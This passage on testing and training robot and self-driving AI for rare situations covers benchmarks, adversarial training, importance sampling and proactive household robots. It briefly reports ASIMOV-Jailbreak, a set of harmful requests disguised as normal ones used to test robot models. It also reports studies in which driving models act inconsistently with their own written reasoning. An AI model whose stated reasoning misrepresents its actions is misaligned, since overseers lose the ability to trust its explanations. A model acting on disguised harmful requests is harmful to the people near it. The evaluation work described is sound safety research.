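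Such odds show which of two systems does better, but a system can win nearly every comparison and still fail at most of its tasks. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the leading language model finishes about one in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Most of that money goes to failed attempts, so the cost would fall to about $12 if the model finished nine in ten. The model could reach that success rate within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. If progress returns to its earlier pace, the model could finish only about a quarter of the tasks by then.

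A second set of real-robot trials shows a similar improvement. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had done either, and 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had all failed.

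These numbers depend partly on the controller and memory the model is given. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. In a simulated test called RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when researchers removed that record. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it, as 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

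RoboArena compares policies on real robots in more varied scenes than one laboratory would think of, because dozens of evaluators at several universities choose their own scenes and tasks. Each evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which and records which did better. But the evaluators still choose ordinary jobs, and a preference for one policy doesn't show whether the other dropped a cup or did something dangerous.

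Language models also make it harder to say what counts as uncommon. Anyone can check whether a LIBERO policy's training data included a moved bottle, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' training data. Playground suggests that the recent jump came from fine-tuning for robot control, since the two leaders do far better with robots than their coding scores predict. Without the training data, an outside tester can't tell whether a scene that seems strange to people was rare for the model.

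### What 96% and 61 out of 100 measure

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids there moved loose metal brackets from a bin into designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

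This is an impressive result for a humanoid on a working production line. However, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 trials would narrow that range to about 95% to 97%.

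Even an exact figure would apply only to one job with one kind of part. On three ordinary tasks, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and set it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored zero on two of the tasks, so these are large gains.

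The factory figure can't show how the robots respond to rare events, because it averages over whatever happened on the line. Suppose something unusual occurred in one trial out of 200, such as a worker's glove lying among the brackets. A robot that mishandled every such trial would lose only half a percentage point. Its other failures could all come from poor dexterity, so a robot with perfect judgement but slightly less dexterity could score lower.

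Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then ten scored episodes in new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

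The rooms, lighting, layouts and objects differed in every scored scene, so the test measures whether a model can apply what it learned in a new room. But the scored scenes vary in the same ways as the practice scenes, so they are new examples of a familiar kind of situation. Each task is an action, such as loading a dish or playing a melody, and the model succeeds by completing it. No published task includes a scene in which the right choice is not to act, such as leaving the dish alone.

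The total also hides how much performance varied between tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Those three tasks and the walking task, which no model failed, account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack. Dishwashers are common household objects, so these failures don't show how rarity affects performance.

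### Few reports from homes and workplaces

The most revealing evidence about driverless cars came from recalls, because they described what the software did. The United States has no close equivalent for robots. Employers must tell OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, when a worker dies, is hospitalized, or loses a limb or an eye in a work accident. Manufacturers must tell CPSC, the product-safety regulator, about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

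Those rules would cover a robot arm that crushes someone's hand, but usually not a care robot that sets out the wrong tablets for someone who notices in time. Developers could learn most from near misses like that. There is also no public count of the hours home robots work to compare with the injuries. The lack of a record like Waymo's in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence either way, because few general-purpose robots work unsupervised in homes and nobody has to report most of their mistakes.

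When injuries do get reported, investigators can't determine the cause from the injury alone. A robot that drops a pan of hot water may have lost its grip, or it may have carried the pan over a child because it failed to account for the child. Investigators would need the robot's camera images, the instruction it was given, the action it selected and the forces it measured.

### Clumsy, or wrong about what to do?

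Nearly all the measurements above record only whether the robot completed the task, so they don't distinguish a robot that tries to do the right thing and can't from one that does the wrong thing, perhaps very well. The argument that assistive robots will have the same gap as driverless cars is mostly about the second kind of failure.

Even a simple failure can be hard to classify. In the RoboColiseum test, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so the fault was in its choice of grip and not in the arms. Yet pots are common, so this was a bad decision in an everyday situation.

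Training on more demonstrations can quickly fix a robot's clumsiness. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had set household challenges that he expected to remain unsolved for a long time. He thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight alone after training on more video demonstrations.

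A robot trained on a thousand demonstrations of spreading peanut butter will become good at it, but it won't learn to stop when the sandwich is for a child with a peanut allergy unless some of the demonstrators stopped for that reason.

Skill can even make the second kind of failure more harmful. Let $q$ be the chance that a robot chooses a dangerous action in some uncommon situation, and $e$ the chance that it succeeds in carrying out what it has chosen. The chance of a completed dangerous action is

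$$P = q\,e$$

If $q$ is 50% and $e$ is 40%, the robot completes the dangerous action 20% of the time. Doubling its skill without improving its judgement raises the figure to 40%. π0.5 followed this pattern in the household-hazard tests described earlier, where further training made it both more capable and more harmful. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in XDOF's tasks doubled in two months, but those tasks don't measure whether its choices in dangerous scenes improved as fast.

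(The formula leaves out harm through clumsiness, which falls as skill rises. For a robot that carries hot water all day, that reduction could easily matter more.)

A test of judgement could use pairs of scenes that need almost the same movements. For example, someone asks a robot to make Tom a peanut butter sandwich in a kitchen with bread, peanut butter and jam on the counter. In one scene, a note about Tom's peanut allergy is in plain view on the refrigerator, and in the other, the note is a shopping list.

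| | Makes the peanut butter sandwich | Offers jam, or asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | Right | Needlessly cautious |
| Allergy note | Dangerous | Right |

The shopping list scene tests whether a robot refuses everything. If testers used only the allergy note, such a robot would look safe even though it would be useless in a home.

Before the test, the robot would have to show that it can make both sandwiches when someone tells it exactly what to do. If it can't open the jam, its failure to offer jam doesn't show that it chose badly. Testers should then score the choice separately from the execution. In the allergy scene, reaching for the peanut butter would count as the dangerous choice and reaching for the jam as the correct one, even if the robot then dropped something.

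Some current tests come closer to this than LIBERO does, but they examine other things. *VLA-GAUGE* scores new tasks separately from disturbances during familiar ones. *Colosseum V2* includes scenes where the instruction is random words or is missing. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. That result is valuable for cases where people try to trick a robot, but in the allergy scene nobody is trying to, and the request itself looks harmless.

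Testers also need enough scenes to detect a difference in error rates. Suppose a robot makes the wrong choice in 2% of ordinary scenes and 10% of uncommon ones. Testers would need about 135 scenes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The uncommon scenes would need to cover many different reasons for the usual action to be wrong, because repeating the allergy scene 135 times would show little beyond how the robot handles allergy notes.

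Testers would also have to check the training data for similar scenes. For a vision-language-action model, this means checking both the text it learned from and the robot demonstrations. Peanut allergies come up constantly in the text but may be absent from the demonstrations. In that case, a robot that fails to account for an allergy has not applied its general knowledge to its actions, and fixing this requires a different approach from teaching it knowledge it never had.

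Finally, the scenes would need to stay private. A developer who has seen the allergy note can add a hundred similar notes to the training data. This would make the robot safer around allergies, but the testers would then have to find another situation that isn't in its training data.

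## Training on rare cases and reasoning through new ones

When a machine mishandles a rare situation, the most direct remedy is to train it on examples of that situation. Developers can search recordings for examples, give them more weight in training, or create them in a simulator. Another remedy is to use a model that reasons in words before it acts, since it might handle situations that were missing from its training examples.

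### Searching the logs

A fleet records far more driving than people could ever watch, so developers filter it automatically. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes filters for logs from Waymo's cars. They pick out a scene if any of these is true:

- two vehicles are within 0.4 seconds of colliding;
- one road user crosses a spot less than a second after another has left it;
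- a vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, or its acceleration changes abruptly;
- the vehicles' paths form a pattern that few other scenes share.

The first three filters find near-crashes, so they would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without coming close to a child or making anyone brake. The fourth filter doesn't need a description of the danger, but it could also miss this case because the car's path may look ordinary.

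Researchers can also seek out rare scenes. For KITScenes LongTail, the dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, a team recorded driving in south-west Germany for two years and chose routes with many construction zones. The team kept 1,000 nine-second scenes, two and a half hours in total.

### Giving rare cases more weight

In ordinary training, each kind of situation counts in proportion to its share $p_k$ of the data. A developer can multiply that share by a weight $w_k$:

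$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k\, L_k(\theta)$$

In the earlier example, Policy B had the lower average error even though it failed in every rare case. Any weight above 1.1 on the rare cases gives Policy A the lower error. With a weight of 10, Policy A's weighted error is 1.99% and Policy B's is 10%.

Such a small correction is enough because rare cases made up a full 1% of the data. Suppose instead that a developer has a million ordinary examples and only ten recordings of a loading school bus. For the two groups to have equal influence, each bus recording needs a weight of 100,000. Half of what training tries to achieve then depends on ten recordings, and a network can do well on them by memorizing ten streets. Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size:

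$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 40$$

The weighted average is about as noisy as an average over 40 equally weighted examples, even though the dataset has a million.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

A simulator can turn one recording into many variations. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) proposes a driving system whose offline part, still under development, would rebuild each situation the car found hard and then change it. In one version a pedestrian steps out half a second earlier, and in another an extra person is hidden behind a parked truck. This would help with the problem of the ten memorized streets.

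Conventional simulators use graphics and physics that programmers wrote, while learned simulators use a network trained on video. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Dreams generates the next camera images from the state of the scene and the car's latest action, so a driving policy can steer through the video and receive images that show the results.

A learned simulator may produce more realistic images, but it can be wrong in the same situations as a learned driver. If its training videos contain hardly any floods, it has little basis for showing what happens when a car drives into one. Pal plans to check corrections in a conventional simulator so that the check doesn't depend on images from a learned model, but a conventional simulator includes deep water only if a programmer has added it.

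### An adversary that looks for failures

Most random variations of a scene are easy to drive through, so practising on them wastes time. In adversarial training, a second learned program, the attacker, controls another car and gets credit when the driving policy does badly. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization*, treats this as a game:

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \; J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_\psi)$$

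Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the driving policy and $\psi$ for those inside the attacker, which determine the traffic $\mathcal{P}_\psi$. $J$ is the driver's expected score, with points for making progress and heavy penalties for colliding or leaving the road. Training repeats these steps:

1. Load a real traffic scene from Waymo's logs into a simulator.
2. Have the attacker, a network that starts out trained on ordinary traffic, propose several paths for another car.
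3. Estimate the driver's score against each path. Simulating every path in full would take too long, so the software compares each one with the driver's most recent drives through the same scene.
4. Pick one path at random, favoring those with low scores for the driver.
5. Let the driver practise against that path and learn by trial and error.
6. Pair up the proposed paths and adjust the attacker so that the worse one for the driver becomes more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic.

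As the driver improves, its weak points change, and the sixth step shifts the attacker towards the new ones. The fourth step uses the formula

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

where $\hat J_k$ is the driver's estimated score against path $k$. Suppose three paths would leave the driver with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the software picks the third path 84% of the time. With $\tau$ near zero it would always pick the worst path, and in the experiments this made for a weaker driver, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With $\tau$ at 5 the choice was close to random, and the attacks found too few weaknesses.

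The researchers trained drivers with six learning algorithms and tested them in five kinds of traffic. These are the average crash rates, with three of the five kinds shown separately:

| What the driver practised against | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | ADV-0's attacks | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Rule-of-thumb attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
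| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

Drivers that practised against ADV-0 handled CAT's attacks better than drivers that had practised against CAT itself, which is good evidence that they learned more than how to beat one opponent. They also did better in rare real scenes that the filters had found in Waymo's logs. When the other cars could react, ADV-0's drivers had near misses in 63% of those scenes, compared with 83% for CAT's drivers and 90% for drivers that had practised only in recorded traffic.

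Attacks that cause more crashes don't necessarily make better training. The rule-of-thumb attacks made a trained driver crash in 70% of scenes and ADV-0's in only 41%, yet practice against ADV-0 produced the safer driver. Perhaps many of the rule-of-thumb crashes were unavoidable, and a driver can't learn much from those.

All of these crash rates are far too high for a real road. The experiments measured the training method's effect only on research policies, so they don't show how much it would help a car that already drives well.

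The same paper offers a guarantee for real traffic:

$$J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_\psi) - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}]}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the highest achievable score, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the attacker's behavior differs from ordinary traffic. The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the model of ordinary traffic, which is doubtful in the cases that matter here. The guarantee is also very loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a common choice, the fraction comes to 140, so the amount subtracted exceeds the highest achievable score unless $D_{KL}$ averages less than about 0.00005. An attacker that has learned anything useful probably differs by more than that, so the crash tests are much better evidence than the theorem.

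### A vision-language model as the adversary

VILTA, the method from Chen and colleagues, gives the attacker's role to a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fixed table first assigns the nearest car a maneuver based on its position, such as braking suddenly if it is in front or cutting in if it is to the side. Simple rules predict the path that car would normally take, and Gemini edits the path to make it more dangerous. Other software then smooths the edited path so that a real car could drive it. Editing a predicted path was important because the paths Gemini wrote from scratch came no closer to the driver than normal ones did.

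In dangerous scenes, VILTA's driver crashed 34% of the time, compared with 57% for a driver trained with CAT. But VILTA's own editing module created those test scenes, so its driver had already trained against the same attacker. ADV-0's results are more convincing because they include attacks from other methods. In normal traffic, VILTA's driver crashed on fewer trips than CAT's but had more collisions per kilometre, mostly because of one of the three towns.

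Chen and colleagues also varied how often the driver practised in dangerous scenes. It crashed in 50% of the dangerous test scenes after training with one dangerous scene for every two normal ones. When the ratio was one to eight, it crashed in 30% and had less than a third as many collisions per kilometre. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the results suggest that too much practice in dangerous scenes can make the driver less safe.

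VILTA lets Gemini change only one car's path, using one of six maneuvers, although Gemini has surely learned about burning cars and escaped horses. ADV-0 doesn't limit its attacker to a list of maneuvers, but a penalty keeps the attacker close to recorded traffic. Neither method can create a scene such as a fire hose lying across the lane.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

After training a car on rare cases, a developer has to find out whether it has become safer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take.

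Let $F$ be the chance of a death in any one mile, and let $R = 1 - F$ be the chance of getting through the mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of getting through $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$. A fleet that is exactly as dangerous as human drivers could also have a clean record by luck. To rule this out with confidence $C$, the chance of such luck has to be no more than $1 - C$:

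$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This distance is $\ln 0.05$ (about $-3.00$) divided by $\ln R$ (about $-1.09 \times 10^{-8}$), where $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a death at the 2013 rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

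One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would cause in 8.8 billion miles. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the requirement would be a few million miles without one.

The calculation now looks less discouraging than it did in 2016. In late 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, a rate at which it would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Koopman called the paper "dated" and said people had since found many limits to such calculations.

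The formula is limited because it assumes the car never changes. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus defect, so the millions of miles driven before that release provided no evidence about the defect. Koopman's list of limits in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* includes mismatched human benchmarks and "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving, which matter to the public regardless of the average.

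### Testing with extra danger

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers learn little about crashes from them. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 drives, and the car being tested crashes in one of every 50 such cut-ins. A tester would then have to simulate about five million drives to see one crash.

The tester can instead make the cut-in happen in half of all drives. In 10,000 drives there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Because the cut-ins are 50,000 times as common as on the road, each crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is $100/50{,}000/10{,}000$, or 2 in 10 million drives, which is correct.

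This method is called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a drive $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)$ is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is right on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every drive that can occur in real traffic and end in a crash.

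Dangerous moments in real traffic are harder to define than a single cut-in. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding cars to find them. Those cars drive normally nearly all the time, but at chosen moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a known probability. Because dangerous moments are also rare in the training data, Feng and colleagues discarded every moment when no crash was near, which removed 99.3% of the data in one experiment. The model controlling the surrounding cars learned from the remaining data, while a version trained on all the data made no progress.

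They then simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the car crashed 1.58 times in 10 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million drives. With the trained traffic, 91,000 drives were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic, but the saving was smaller than that because the crashes had unequal weights, which made the estimate noisier. It took nearly 300 of them to match the precision of 30 ordinary crashes.

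Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks, feeding simulated traffic into its software. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each.

The formula corrects for oversampling but not for errors in $P(x)$. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. Suppose a car's true crash rate is 5 in 10 million drives, with 2 from cut-ins and 3 from flooded roads. A simulator without floods will give an estimate of 2 in 10 million, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

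### Models that reason in words

Yu and colleagues argue that driving systems now fail more because they reason badly about rules, intentions and unfamiliar scenes than because they sense poorly. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are meant to address this. Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, takes in camera images, written directions and the car's recent positions. It outputs a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation, such as "Stop for the stationary lead vehicle blocking our lane ahead".

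What such a model knows from text can help in a rare scene only if it changes the path.

The KITScenes researchers tested this on 400 of their rare scenes. They asked each model what it would do with the steering and the speed, first over three seconds and then over the next two. That made four stated actions per scene. A small language model turned each statement into a list of numbers $z$ and matched it to the closest of a fixed set of actions, such as slowing down or steering slightly left:

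$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\, \cos(z, \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the list of numbers for action $c$. Simple rules then worked out the actual steering and speed changes from the path the model had planned. The coherence score is the share of the four stated actions that match the planned ones.

The researchers also scored each path from 0 to 10. A path like an expert driver's gets up to 10, a safe path that ignores the instruction gets up to 4, and a crash gets 0. They then used a simple model of how a car moves to turn each AI model's stated actions into a path, and scored that path too.

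| Model | Scenes where all four actions matched | Score of its own path | Score of a path built from its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

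Matching all four actions is a strict standard. Alpamayo 2 met it in only 14% of scenes, but it carried out 56% of its stated actions. Even so, the model that drove best in the test acted inconsistently with its stated actions in most scenes.

For eight of the ten models tested, the path built from the words scored higher than the model's own path. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is "usually right" when the two disagree, but "usually better" would be more accurate, since most of these paths still scored around 4. Part of the gain may come from the conversion, which always produces a drivable path, while some of the models planned very poor ones. Giving the converter a fixed instruction to go straight at a constant speed would show how much of the gain comes from the conversion alone.

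The Alpamayo models were the two exceptions. The researchers conclude that these models drive better by not following their own reasoning, which is worse than their driving. But the path converted from Alpamayo 2's reasoning scored higher than the path from any other model's reasoning. Even a human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion, so the conversion loses a lot of detail. That loss can lower a good driver's score more than a bad driver's.

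The models' written reasoning seems to have had little influence on their driving. When researchers blocked the models from using it, Alpamayo 2's score went from 5.06 to 5.10 and OneVL's from 3.91 to 3.85. When they made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the driving paths stayed largely sensible.

This weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy. The paper reports that reasoning models do better in rare scenes than models that don't reason. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06, well above the 3.52 of the best non-reasoning model, although AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored below two of the three models that don't. But if Alpamayo 2 does equally well without its reasoning, its advantage must come from something else, such as its training data or size. It may have learned general knowledge that affects its driving even when it doesn't put that knowledge into words.

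The researchers scored planned paths without driving them, so none of the scenes tested how other traffic would react. They also point out that a model may reason internally in ways its words don't show. And the test can't rule out that words would matter more in a model designed to base its path on them.

### Separate checks on a slow reasoner

Pal's Patronus has such a design, since Alpamayo 1.5 can affect the car only through its words. Twenty times a second, a conventional planner draws up a menu of up to six options: keep going, shift slightly left or right, change lanes left or right, or stop. It removes any path that passes too close to an obstacle. The required gap grows with speed:

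$$m(v) = 0.40 + 0.05\,v$$

in metres, with $v$ in metres per second, so at the planner's cruising speed of 8.3 it is 0.82 metres. Alpamayo then picks from the remaining options. If it asks for something outside the menu, a separate check has to agree. A request for sudden acceleration, for instance, needs a vehicle closing in fast from behind. An emergency brake can override everything.

Pal audited 36 simulated drives, about 33 minutes in all, and reports the faults. The check on unusual requests never received one because other software had already translated Alpamayo's requests into menu options. The car carried out the default option, to keep going, 91% of the time. It got stuck and asked Alpamayo for an escape plan eight times, and carried out a plan in three of those cases. It spent 23% of the time waiting for these plans.

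In Pal's test, Alpamayo took about 11 seconds to answer, longer than the 6.4 seconds its planned path covers. A car moving at 8.3 metres a second travels about 90 metres in 11 seconds. Pal ran a compressed version on a consumer graphics card, so better hardware would help, but Yu and colleagues also consider the conflict between slow reasoning and fast control unresolved.

Pal has not yet compared Patronus with its conventional planner alone, so the audit can't show whether the reasoning made the car safer. The car also received every position directly from the simulator, so it never had to recognize anything.

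The design protects against collisions caused by a model's fluent but wrong reasoning, but its checks mostly concern distances. A path past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out may keep a proper distance from everything, so it would remain an option. The traffic-law checks cover red lights and speeding, and they only give warnings. If Alpamayo didn't reject the path, nothing else in Patronus would stop the car from passing the bus.

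### The same remedies in a home

Versions of most of these remedies exist for household robots, though researchers have tested them less. LIBERO-Plus includes 20,000 recordings of altered scenes for training, much like the scenes driving simulators supply, but none of them show toddlers or open pill bottles.

An adversary for household robots could follow the steps of ADV-0, moving a toy, a glass or a simulated child and keeping the changes that made the robot do worst. But it would need a way to score harm. On the road, much of that score can come from collisions, which a simulator detects automatically. In a home, someone has to define each dangerous arrangement in advance, as Chang and colleagues did. The adversary could then find new ways to reach those arrangements, but it couldn't find kinds of harm that no one had defined.

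Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the accelerated testing method could also serve medical robots. In homes, oversampling would still help testers find failures, but they couldn't convert the results into a real-world failure rate without $P(x)$, and there is no large record of how often, for example, a toddler walks up while a robot is holding tablets. Such a record exists for traffic because sensors on public roads collected the data.

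Robots also reason in words. π0.5, for example, names a subtask before it moves. Other research has found that robots cope better with new tasks and places when they state their goals and plans first. Three of the models in the KITScenes test were built for robots, but the test covered only driving.

The closest household equivalent is Chang and colleagues' comparison of the dangers models recognized with the actions they took. An experiment in which researchers block or scramble the reasoning is still missing. With π0.5, they could replace "pick up the plate" with nonsense, as Zhou and colleagues did with a person's instruction, and see whether the arms do anything different.

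### Cases nobody foresaw

Waymo's school-bus defect is a good test of these remedies because apparently nobody expected it. Searching logs from before August 2025 would not have found it, since the cars didn't yet behave that way. Giving school-bus scenes more weight in training might have helped if the new prediction method had been trained on too few of them, but someone would first have had to suspect a problem with buses.

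ADV-0 would have made this problem worse. Its score rewards progress and penalizes collisions, so a car that safely passes a stopped bus scores higher than one that waits. The attacker would not register passing as a failure, and the driver would learn to pass. An adversary can find situations its makers never imagined, but only if the score already counts the outcome as bad.

Adversarial training goes well beyond the recorded cases. It can find a combination of speeds and gaps that no person would have thought to write down, which is more valuable when such rare combinations together make up a larger share of what the system will encounter. Adversarial training can't add a kind of object or a rule that the simulator lacks.

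In principle, a reasoning model could help even in situations that no simulator covers, because people have written at length about school buses, floods and police officers. On present evidence, though, developers can't rely on correct written reasoning to produce the correct movement. They could train models to follow their written reasoning more closely, or build the path from it, as the KITScenes researchers did. Either change would make good reasoning more useful, but would also increase the danger from mistakes in the reasoning.

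Even good general knowledge might not have prevented the school-bus defect, because no text on the internet describes how two features of one company's software will interact after an update. A developer can look for such conflicts by rerunning a large library of old scenes after every release. A scene in which a school bus stays stopped long enough for the car to start moving could reveal the defect, even if the library had no example of the defect itself.

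## Anticipating what people need and what could go wrong

Rerunning old scenes shows how a machine responds to a situation that has already begun, but developers also want machines to look ahead. A robot can anticipate a need by setting out the cereal before anyone asks, or a hazard by lifting an open bag slowly so that nothing spills. Whether the bag spills depends mostly on physics, while what a person needs depends on their goals, which the robot can't observe.

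### Working back from actions to goals

A robot has to infer a goal from what the person does. If $g$ is a possible goal and $a$ is an action, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The probability of a goal given the action is proportional to how well the goal explains the action, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand (the prior). The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

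Suppose a resident takes a bowl from the cupboard at eight in the morning. The resident is as likely to take out a bowl when having breakfast as when baking, but has breakfast 30 times as often, so the odds are 30 to 1 for breakfast. Then the resident reaches for the flour. If reaching for flour is 800 times as likely when baking as when having breakfast, the odds become about 27 to 1 for baking.

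### Learning a household's routine

A robot can learn these priors by watching a household. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) trained a model to predict where objects would move in the next half hour, so that a robot could move them there first. They simulated five households, with daily schedules based on the habits of 21 online workers. Of the objects the simulated person later used, the model moved 40.5% to the right place and 3.8% to a wrong one, and left the rest alone. The best earlier method got 29.4% right and 15.3% wrong. In a household with irregular breakfasts, the model sensibly did nothing at breakfast, but this meant it gave no help with that meal.

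A later system, SLaTe-PRO, also uses labels for what the person is doing, such as "having breakfast". Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) measured its performance in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the robot makes few wrong moves and misses few chances to help. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57 overall, compared with 0.43 for the 2022 model. It scored 0.97 on toothpaste in a household where brushing times varied by about five minutes, but 0.43 on objects from activities whose start times varied by more than an hour.

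Those tests compared predictions with recordings of people who never reacted to a robot. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026), the simulated person can accept the robot's help, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The table gives the share of a person's moves that each system saved, after subtracting the extra moves needed to undo its mistakes.

| System | Person follows a script | Person reacts to the robot |
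|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK, a 2025 system | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP, the paper's own system | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's next moves | 51.3% | 44.4% |

With STREAK, the person who reacted made about 2.6 times as many moves as they would have without a robot. Errors compounded, as they do in imitation learning, because each wrong move left the home in an arrangement rare in the training data.

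GAP uses a language model to sort past activity into goals, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and learns the usual order of steps for each. It infers the current goal with Bayes' rule, predicts the next one, and acts only when its confidence is high enough and the timing is right. If the person undoes a move, GAP stops repeating it for a while. The person still had to correct the position of objects in another 11.7% of their moves.

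GPT-4o-mini, an old, small language model, played the reacting person and also served as the "language model alone", so the table is poor evidence about what current models could do. The results also depend heavily on how the person is simulated. STREAK ranks second among the real systems with the scripted person but does enormous damage with the reacting one. Only a study with real residents could show which simulation is more realistic.

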